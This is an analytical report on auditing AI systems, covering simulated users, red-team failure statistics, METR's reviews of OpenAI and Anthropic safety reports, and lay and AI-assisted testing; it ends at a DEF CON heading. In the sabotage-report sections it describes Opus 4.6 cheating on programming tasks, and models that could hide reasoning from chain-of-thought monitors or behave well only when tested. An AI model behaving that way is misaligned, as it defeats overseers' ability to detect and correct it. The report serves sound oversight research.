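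Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they relied on one physician for much of the checking. So the original auditors' finding that the product mishandled these particular cases still stands, but 51.6% can't be taken as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. The original auditors deserve credit for releasing their scenarios and results, which let others work this out. Other researchers have reused the scenarios too. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, for example, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran them on a tool for physicians.

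### Simulated users and donated data

Some systems' output depends on a user's past activity. YouTube, for example, bases recommendations on what a person has watched, so an auditor needs a viewing history as well as a query. One solution is to simulate users. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, researchers programmed web browsers to open the homepage, search, watch videos and record every recommendation. They set the language to Kyrgyz, ran the browsers on computers inside the country and used each simulated user only once, so that one test could not influence the next.

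These simulated users, known as sock puppets, give the auditor complete control over their behaviour, but platforms can ban them. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit, and that the researchers found 15 more banned afterwards. In Italy the bans came so quickly that they couldn't run the audit. They also asked TikTok for the accounts' data under European privacy law, to check whether the platform had registered what the bots did. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Without this check, an auditor might have concluded that liking a video has no effect on recommendations. The paper also found that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that results soon went out of date.

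A scripted bot behaves much more simply than a person, so some auditors now have language models play the users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) takes its simulated users' characteristics from survey data. The researchers argue that any oddity in the model's behaviour cancels out when they compare the same simulated user under different conditions. This works only if the oddity stays constant across conditions, which it won't if real people would react differently from the model to the thing the auditor is changing.

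Real and simulated users can get very different results from the same system. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what was wrong with a fictional patient, with or without a chatbot's help. When given the full case directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people who used a search engine or whatever else they liked. When language models played the patients, the figure was 60.7%, and they did best on different cases than people did. Real users often left out important symptoms, and their first message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The chatbots dated from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but an auditor would still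 need to test them with real people to know.

The alternative is to ask real users for their records. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study in which 347 TikTok users donated data that no simulation could supply, showing what they liked and how much of each video they watched. But people who volunteer their records differ from people who don't. The 237 users of the chatbot service Character.AI who donated their conversations for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) were more likely than other participants to be single, to have used chatbots for a long time and to confide in them. The paper's text describes them as heavier users, but one of its tables describes them as lighter ones. The researchers applied a statistical correction, which can only account for differences they measured. Donated records also don't let an auditor change one thing and see what happens, so they are better for finding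 out what people encounter than why.

### Whether a failure exists, and how often it happens

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample, but adversarial testers deliberately choose inputs they expect to cause trouble. When an attempt fails, they change the wording and try again. If 60 of their 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced a forbidden or harmful output) is 30%. That figure depends on the testers' skill and persistence as well as on the system.

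To estimate a system's failure rate in ordinary use from a red team's results, an auditor needs to know how often real users do what the testers did. The overall rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind of conversation, weighted by how common each kind is. If one conversation in 10,000 resembles the testers' attempts, and 30% of those fail, they contribute three failures per 100,000 conversations. If one in 100 resembles them, the same 30% failure rate contributes 300. Usually only the developer knows how common each kind of conversation is.

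A low failure rate in ordinary use may not make a system safe, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. For that kind of danger, a single demonstrated failure may matter more than any average. At the scale of ChatGPT Health, even a rare failure affects many people. An auditor who ran 3,000 random tests without a failure could only estimate that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If 40 million people each asked one question a day, that rate would still allow up to 40,000 bad answers daily.

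Random sampling also often misses rare cases. If one conversation in 2,000 involves a particular dialect or disability, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none. An auditor can deliberately include more people from a rare group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with darker-skinned women, but has to think of the group first. Before their study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested how well gender classifiers worked across ethnicities, using country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity. None of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. It had plenty of data, but a larger sample from the same ten places would not have filled the gap.

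## What does a qualitative audit examine that a measurement cannot?

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which took the figures from the company's August 2026 risk report. Outsiders could not have found this gap with any number of prompts to the public product, because it was on platforms they couldn't use. Finding it required someone to list every route into the models and check whether the filters ran on each one.

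Qualitative auditors trace who approved a decision and on what evidence, and check whether a written safety argument follows from its data. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, not only its products, partly because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released.

### From records to findings

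*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available evidence into four kinds. The first is easy to provide and reveals little, while the last is the most sensitive.

| Evidence | Examples | What a reviewer can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, managers' signed statements | Who is supposed to be responsible |
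| Procedural | Process documents, approval emails, internal reports | Whether a procedure exists and who signed off a decision |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, walkthroughs | What people do in practice |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools, the model itself | Whether a safeguard ran and worked |

A reviewer can trace a decision by starting with the approval of a release and working back to the report the approver read, then to the test results behind that report. In a walkthrough, the reviewer follows a procedure from start to finish and notes who is responsible for each step. Interviews can reveal shortcuts and habits that the documents don't mention.

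To check a safety argument, a reviewer lists its claims, finds the evidence for each one, and asks whether the conclusion would still hold if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has published several such reviews. It judges each major claim on whether the company presented its evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees. It then grades every objection as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably change the main conclusion.

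Published criteria limit arbitrary judgement because readers can see what each grade means and dispute it. A second review also helps. Anthropic had an internal team review the first report that METR examined, and published both reviews together. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Such corrections could hide the original fault, so in 2026 METR published two versions of its reviews, one of the document as first received and one that accounted for the company's changes. It recommends reading the first version.

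METR gives a single rating for each claim and does not report how often its own readers disagreed, so outsiders can't tell how many of METR's "significant" issues another careful reader would have called minor. Reuel and colleagues, by contrast, published an agreement rate for their volunteers' scores.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model, and a malicious user can retrain it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore retrained a copy itself to see whether a hostile version would reach what its safety framework calls "High" capability in biological and chemical weapons or in cyberattacks. It concluded that the copy did not. Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang.

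The reviewers received a draft of OpenAI's paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in a similar way. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The review's scope was narrow, since OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR (2025) did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea.

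METR made 17 recommendations, several of them about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA, so the judgement that a model fell short of "High" could depend heavily on that test. METR asked for further checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test and a new test built from procedures that are not available online.

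METR could not find out exactly what would have counted as "High". OpenAI first said that it decided through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. METR therefore could not confirm that OpenAI had set them before seeing the results.

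In its card, OpenAI nevertheless lists clarifying these criteria among the recommendations it implemented. METR counted that recommendation as only partly addressed, but someone who read only the card would have thought it was fully implemented. This difference probably explains why OpenAI reported acting on nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

The card is more informative about the advice that OpenAI rejected. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It gave reasons for declining three that the reviewers had marked urgent. One of these was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal. That seems reasonable, since METR thought a lot depended on it.

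### Anthropic's sabotage reports

A few days after publishing its account of the gpt-oss review, which examined a method, METR published a review of a complete safety argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report had concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. It relied on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

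METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions its judgement depended on, for example that no training had suppressed an ability the tests were meant to detect.

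Monitors watch a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. If training penalises a model for expressing bad intentions there, it may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside tester would have had great difficulty discovering such pressure, because its likely symptom is a chain of thought that looks innocent.

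METR agreed that the overall risk was low but still considered Anthropic overconfident on some points. It thought a model might pursue a bad goal without putting any reasoning about it into words, and might recognise tests and behave well during them. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones.

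METR could not verify everything it relied on. Anthropic gave it estimates of how much effective computing power had increased from an earlier model to Opus 4. These estimates mattered for judging what Opus 4 could do, but METR had no direct way to check them. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence that employees' accounts matched the company's answers.

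In February 2026 METR began reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disputes how much Anthropic could conclude from finding no dangerous goals in its tests. METR had its own evidence of less serious misbehaviour. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs. Such cases led METR to suspect that Anthropic's assessment had missed other problems.

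Anthropic's private answers to METR sometimes reduced its concern and sometimes increased it. Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could secretly carry out side tasks, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than the published score. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections.

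### The survey of 16 employees

A third review shows that reading documents can correct a number, and that measurements can support a conclusion that the documents don't. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

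METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the questionnaire and on Anthropic's account of the follow-up. Three employees had at first said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, but one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

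The negative answers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The most reassuring option on the form was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. The label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low estimates. The follow-up could have had the same effect, since Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it could not check the conversations themselves.

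METR judged the report's evidence inadequate and said that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of two pieces of outside evidence. It had measured how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. A company deciding whether to release its next model can make measurements like METR's beforehand, but it won't have months of public use to reassure it.

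### Does the company follow its own safety framework?

METR's reviews mostly concern whether an argument is sound, but a company can also fail to carry out a sound plan. Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its published safety framework. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025, and two, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning these reviews. Six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

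The reviewer first has to turn each promise into actions that staff either took or didn't take. Suppose a company promises that its safety argument for a model will remain accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues break that promise into five checks, including whether two named employees monitor the argument, whether the team reviews the possible threats every quarter, and whether it meets after each release. The reviewer then carries out a random selection of such checks and records any deviations.

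Some promises are too vague for an auditor to check. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so it could consult nobody and still comply. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such wording with conditions that would trigger a consultation. Otherwise a company could pass its review because it had promised very little.

Frameworks also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. An earlier policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It also describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as public goals, not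 hard commitments, so a compliance reviewer could report that Anthropic had missed one, but not that it had broken a promise. Judging whether the new policy is strict enough would take a separate review of its adequacy.

Employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or expect nothing to change. They may also benefit financially from a release that a bad finding would delay. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection, and a clear explanation of what staff may tell the reviewer. They took these ideas from auditing in other industries and did not test them at an AI company.

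### What if the company shows only what suits it?

A company under review usually chooses which documents to provide, writes the answers and sets the scope. It may also control what the reviewer publishes. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft and the published version of its gpt-oss paper, saying that drafts are confidential. Anthropic could have vetoed both of the 2026 reviews but did not. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redacting sensitive information.

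The company can also influence whether a review happens. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the company has significantly redacted its report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but the blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report, which disclosed the missing bioweapon filters.

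Reviewers can reduce this dependence by comparing sources that the company would find hard to coordinate. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the report. METR's own tests of the models are another check, because they don't depend on the company's account of its results.

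Reviewers who see the full document can also tell the public whether the redactions matter. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement protects readers if a company hides something important from the public but shows it to the reviewer, though not if the company hides it from both. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far an audit relies on the company's word, but the level that would let an auditor rule out serious deception is not yet feasible.

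But reviewers look for mistakes as well as deception, and they can catch mistakes a company hasn't noticed even if they can't force it to answer. After METR asked for more detail, Anthropic itself supplied the facts that exposed both the doubtful answer about training pressure and the miscounted survey response.

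## What can testers without technical training find that experts miss?

Auditors who read a company's records or run a planned set of tests still have to decide which harms to look for. Whether an output is harmful often depends on a language, a religion, a disability, a job or a place, and people who live with these notice harms that engineers don't. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after the launch that the software called mosques and synagogues "churches", an error that more tests for gender and racial bias would not have found.

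Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for when people discover, investigate and try to understand a system's harmful behaviour while using it in daily life. They argue that formal audits miss such behaviour mainly because some harms appear only in situations the auditors did not foresee, and because auditors may lack the background to recognise a harm even when they see it.

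The best-known case of testing by people without technical training began when a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself with a Black colleague, whose face the video-calling service Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's software automatically cropped the picture to show only Madland. Other users then tried their own pictures and posted results for and against a racial pattern. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but its team had not anticipated how people would use it. The users chose their own tests. In a crowdsourced audit, by contrast, researchers hire people to do small tasks that the researchers have designed, so the results still depend largely on what the researchers thought to ask.

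Researchers or programmers started several of these cases, which weakens them as evidence about non-technical testers. But these people usually noticed the problem in their own lives. Sweeney, a researcher, investigated Google's advertising after a search linked her own name to an arrest record, and Alciné, a programmer, noticed that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends "gorillas". Shen and colleagues also picked campaigns that had attracted attention, and such cases can't show how often users raise false alarms or how many harms nobody notices.

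### Turning an opinion into evidence

A developer can easily dismiss a complaint about one output as an isolated error. To show a pattern, a user would normally have to label thousands of outputs. For *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a tool that reduces this work to about 20 labels. They tried it on Perspective API, a widely used system that scores online comments for toxicity.

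The tester first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the score at which the system starts to treat a comment as toxic. IndieLabel then predicts how the tester would rate every other comment in a much larger collection. It uses collaborative filtering, the method film services use to predict what a viewer will like from the ratings of viewers with similar tastes. The tool bases its predictions on the individual ratings of the people who labelled the system's training data, instead of an average. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), this step takes about 30 seconds.

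Next, the tester chooses a topic, and a chart shows where the system's scores differ from the ratings predicted for the tester. The tester can open individual comments, select examples and write a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. IndieLabel measures the system against one person's judgement instead of the fixed set of labels that most evaluations treat as correct.

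Seventeen people without technical training used the tool and found problems that earlier expert audits had reported, as well as some that those audits had largely missed. The system gave low scores to veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, and high scores to slurs that the targeted groups now use for themselves. It also flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

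Lam and colleagues compared their testers with past audits, not with experts who had the same tool and the same half hour. Their results show that experts had overlooked these problems, but not that experts were unable to find them. The tool also only estimates how a tester would rate each comment. If few of the original labellers shared the tester's background, it has little data to work from, so its errors are likely to be largest for the people whose views the training data represent worst. Testers can guard against this by reading the comments they cite and checking that they themselves disagree with the system.

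IndieLabel later became available as a public web app. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* describes lack of expertise as a major barrier for users, who often don't have the computing skills, time and resources to investigate a system methodically.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps people test image generators with support from other users instead of a statistical model. Testers can see worked examples and what others have already tried, report problems in a structured form, and discuss and verify each other's findings. Forty-five students tested an image generator for 40 minutes and filed 164 reports, followed by an optional three-week online discussion. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry reviewed the results and generally thought they could act on them.

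Most of the reports concerned race and gender bias, which developers already test for more than most other social harms. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, note that young people who audited generative AI in other studies also reported these biases most often. Non-technical testers, like experts, apparently look first for harms they have heard about. Park and colleagues also say that testers' past experience, identity and expectations affect what they find, citing *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people search for harmful behaviour. A large group of similar students may therefore add less than a small group of people with varied backgrounds.

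### Who has the relevant knowledge?

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where the state requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. The researchers showed the teachers real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths puzzle for children in Honolulu about friends picking pineapples. The arithmetic was fine, but pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of the islands, and teachers said that pineapples did not represent them. They would have preferred a puzzle about taro, a crop their pupils know.

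Teachers noticed faults in AI output that an outsider could easily have missed. A picture of a "modern classroom in Hawai'i" reminded them of the 1980s. The children in it all looked Polynesian, although one teacher estimated that about 30% of the pupils at their school were white. Another teacher had asked ChatGPT to organise the year's *mo'olelo*, or traditional stories, and noticed that it had mixed up two stories about Maui.

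Some of the teachers missed them too. In one workshop, a few said of the pineapple puzzle that they "don't see it being biased". Teachers in the same workshop had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not tell that the AI had drawn it wrongly. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop expected that colleagues newly arrived from the mainland would use such a picture "without thinking twice". Teaching in Hawai'i was not enough to spot these problems, so a developer who recruited "teachers in Hawai'i" might have got a panel that approved the picture.

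Zhao and colleagues were designing tools, not measuring how well teachers detect errors. They chose the examples and began with a talk about bias in AI, so we can't tell from the workshops how often teachers would have noticed these faults unprompted. But half of the teachers said they had already come across bias when using AI for their work.

The teachers' ideas for tools also show a limit of ordinary accuracy tests. Different teachers of Hawaiian tradition pass on different versions of a story or proverb, so there may be no single correct text to compare an output with. An auditor who counted every departure from one version as an error would mark some legitimate versions wrong. Several participants wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person.

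### When people from the same group disagree

IndieLabel's testers disagreed about a slur for people with an intellectual disability. Some objected only when a comment used it as an insult, while others thought the word was never acceptable. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that audits often hide such disagreements by assuming that everyone of one race or gender experiences harm in the same way. A few representatives of a community can also hide disagreements if they reflect the views of its more powerful members.

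Cha, who also worked on the Hawai'i study, thinks the difficulty grows when a chatbot adapts to each user. Many audits start every test with an empty memory, so they miss behaviour that develops over many conversations. A person's view can also change. Someone might at first welcome food suggestions from their own culture, then find them reductive after learning to recognise stereotypes.

Cha argues that having a personalised system learn what each user finds harmful, as a developer might suggest, would place most of the work on the people it misjudges most often. They would have to correct it repeatedly and reveal more about themselves, while users who fit its assumptions would have little to do. Cha's position paper presents no new data, so it doesn't establish how often these harms occur or how much extra work those users would face. It also sets aside harms on which people broadly agree,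 such as slurs and openly abusive content.

An auditor still needs some standard, since a system can't satisfy people who want opposite things. A sensible report would state how many testers from the group objected, describe their reasons and keep minority views visible. The developer would then have to choose openly. Michelle Lam told Stanford HAI roughly the same thing, that developers should decide consciously how a system will behave where people disagree.

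### Failures in ordinary use

Most people use chatbots to get something done, not to make them fail. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, built a browser extension that lets users submit a full conversation along with what they were trying to do, how it turned out and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports on ChatGPT, 194 of which had a transcript the researchers could read.

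The average satisfaction score was 4.19, yet students reported failures in 45 of the 194 conversations, or about 23%. In the most common failure, the model answered a different question from the one the student had asked. One student continued for 16 more exchanges and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but wrote that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time. The transcript looked like a success, so a developer who had only that and the rating would have had no reason to investigate.

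Conversations with at least one follow-up question failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues think this suggests that long conversations often reflect difficulty rather than enthusiasm. The students' comments fit this interpretation, although harder tasks would also produce longer conversations and more failures.

The 23% is not a failure rate for ChatGPT, because students chose which conversations to report and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, good or bad. Students could also report only the problems they noticed, so a false answer they believed would go unreported. They spotted factual errors in seven conversations, a count that Ojewale and colleagues treat as a minimum.

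### AI help for human testers

Testers who don't know where to begin may benefit from suggestions. Park and colleagues, several of whom work at eBay, asked 71 students from one US university course to find faults in an AI shopping assistant. Most had no experience of red teaming, but some studied computer science, so not all were non-technical. Each student spent 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers. One helper suggested things to try, another looked for failures in the finished conversation and rated their severity, and the third drafted a report. About half of the students had the help first and half second, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sessions.

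| | Without AI help | With AI help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate per tester | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Different approaches per tester | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure per tester | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated High or Critical | 14% | 43% |
| Typical (median) length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35 had no successes in either session, so the large average gain came from fewer than half of the group. Together, the students had already tried every approach and every type of failure without help, so the helpers made individual students more versatile but did not lead the group to a new type of failure.

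Even the attempts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted session, at 12.9% against 4.4%. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as several said they did. But six students said the suggestions drew them towards a particular style. One said that after using a few, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style". If thousands of testers used the same helper, their attempts might become more alike and lose some of the variety that makes non-technical testers useful.

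The helpers influenced judgement even more. The students had AI drafts for 160 reports and submitted 150 of them unchanged. The failure-finding helper flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and in 96% of those, the student recorded the same category of failure as the AI. Some students complained that it flagged harmless answers.

The students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes, so they must have kept the AI's category for many exchanges where they did not think the attack had worked. They also rated 133 assisted attempts as High or Critical, more than twice the number of successes. A manager who saw only the severity ratings would form a much worse opinion of the assistant than one who saw the success rate.

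The rise from 4.0% to 14.2% may not come entirely from students finding more faults. Each student decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and in the assisted session an AI had usually just told them that something was wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the rise came from better testing and how much from students being more willing to call an answer a failure.

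The order of work seems to matter here. Testers still judge the answers themselves when an AI helper suggests things to try, but if it gives its own judgement first, many won't bother to object. Recording the tester's judgement before showing the AI's could help, though the study did not test this.

### How do lay testers compare with experts and machines?

Automated red teaming can make far more attempts than people can. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google describes using prompted Gemini models as attackers and other Gemini models as judges. It says this has greatly shortened the time from finding a problem to fixing it, and presents the method as a complement to human red teaming. An attacker, a judge and a target from the same family may share blind spots. For example, they could all miss that a pineapple puzzle is offensive in Hawai'i, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

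The medical study by Bean and colleagues showed that simulated people are not a safe replacement for real ones. It compared the two directly, but it measured how well patients got help, not how many faults each group could find.

Some evidence supports matching testers to the group that an output concerns. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind did this in a red-teaming method called STAR and reported that it made ratings of harm to particular groups more sensitive. More sensitive ratings help find problems, but we can't conclude that they are more accurate, because there is no objectively correct rating of offence to compare them with.

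None of the studies in this section gave lay testers, experts and an automated attacker the same system, time and instructions. Instructions alone might produce a difference in results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 works on manual red teaming and 190 on automated red teaming, and found that instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named one precise risk.

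Feffer and colleagues then rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed these 45 versions in 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm. The study did not vary the testers' expertise, and people may respond differently from an AI attacker. But if a company gives its experts a detailed brief and the public a single sentence, it can't attribute the difference in results to expertise.

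A fair comparison would assign the same brief at random to experts and lay testers and have judges assess the outputs without knowing who produced them. The judges would need to include specialists and people from the communities concerned. The comparison would also have to count distinct faults as well as measure success rates. Suppose experts find 40 faults and lay testers find 25, including 15 that the experts missed. The lay testers found fewer faults, but dropping them would lose 15 of the 55 known faults.

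Lay testers have clear disadvantages. Someone with no training in biology can't tell whether a chatbot's laboratory instructions would work, so they can't judge whether an alarming answer is dangerous or nonsense. Lay testers may also accept a wrong answer about law or medicine because it sounds confident. One student in the MonitrLLM trial caught section numbers taken from an outdated edition of a text, which a reader unfamiliar with it would probably have missed. Specialists are also better at attacks that require knowledge of software. In Park and colleagues' study, 35 of the 71 testers found nothing in 24 minutes, so a short session with a few inexperienced testers provides little reassurance about a system.

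### Distress, pay and free labour

Red teaming can require people to read abusive material and sometimes to invent it. Recruiting testers from the group under attack improves the evidence, but it exposes the people most likely to be hurt to the worst material about their group. Park and colleagues point out that automated tools could take over some of the inventing, but someone still has to read the results. The researchers' survey asked mainly about the tools and the students' strategies, so it doesn't show whether AI help made the work less distressing. Giving testers the right to refuse a subject or stop at any time would protect them more directly, although the audit then has to report which subjects it covered less thoroughly.

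Rewards for testers vary. Zhao and colleagues gave each teacher a $40 gift card for a one-hour workshop. The students who tested MonitrLLM for two weeks entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, an average of about $11.50 per student. Feffer and colleagues found that incentives in past exercises ranged from fixed payments and prizes to appeals to help make AI safer.

Critics object that unpaid testing lets a company save on quality control by relying on people its product has already failed. Deng and colleagues discuss this as "invisible labor" and raise the question of fair pay. Cha adds that people who report harms may never benefit, because audits often aim to produce recommendations for developers and don't help the user at the time.

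One defence of unpaid testing is that users already notice and complain about these faults without pay, and that a tool like IndieLabel gives their complaints a better chance of being taken seriously. This argument has some force when users start an audit for their own reasons, but much less when a company plans the exercise, sets the questions and uses the answers to improve a commercial product, because the testers are then doing work that the company would otherwise have to pay someone to do.

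Paying testers can create a conflict of interest. Li and colleagues note that a user audit becomes a second-party audit when a company hires people to test its system. A paid tester may hesitate to offend the client or want to be invited back. Funding from a regulator, a charity or an independent fund would avoid most of this conflict, as long as the funder does not choose the findings.

Testers may also want control over what they contribute. Teachers in Hawai'i feared that outsiders would misuse cultural material, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that the community should control any database of flagged outputs. The teachers disagreed about who should run it. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school.

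MonitrLLM lets users delete their reports at any time, and its developers told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations. That was a reasonable precaution, but a study that excludes these conversations will provide little evidence of how well chatbots answer the questions people ask about illness, debt and family trouble.

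## What have public red-teaming exercises found, and how far can their counts be trusted?

Public red-teaming exercises let large groups of outsiders test the same AI systems under the same rules. Organisers persuade developers to supply models. They then write scenarios or challenges, such as getting a meal planner to suggest a forbidden ingredient, and recruit testers by invitation or open enrolment. Testers usually don't know whose model they are using. When they think they have made the model fail, they submit the conversation, and judges accept or reject it. Most exercises award points and prizes, and some organisers publish the conversations afterwards.

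### DEF CON, 2023

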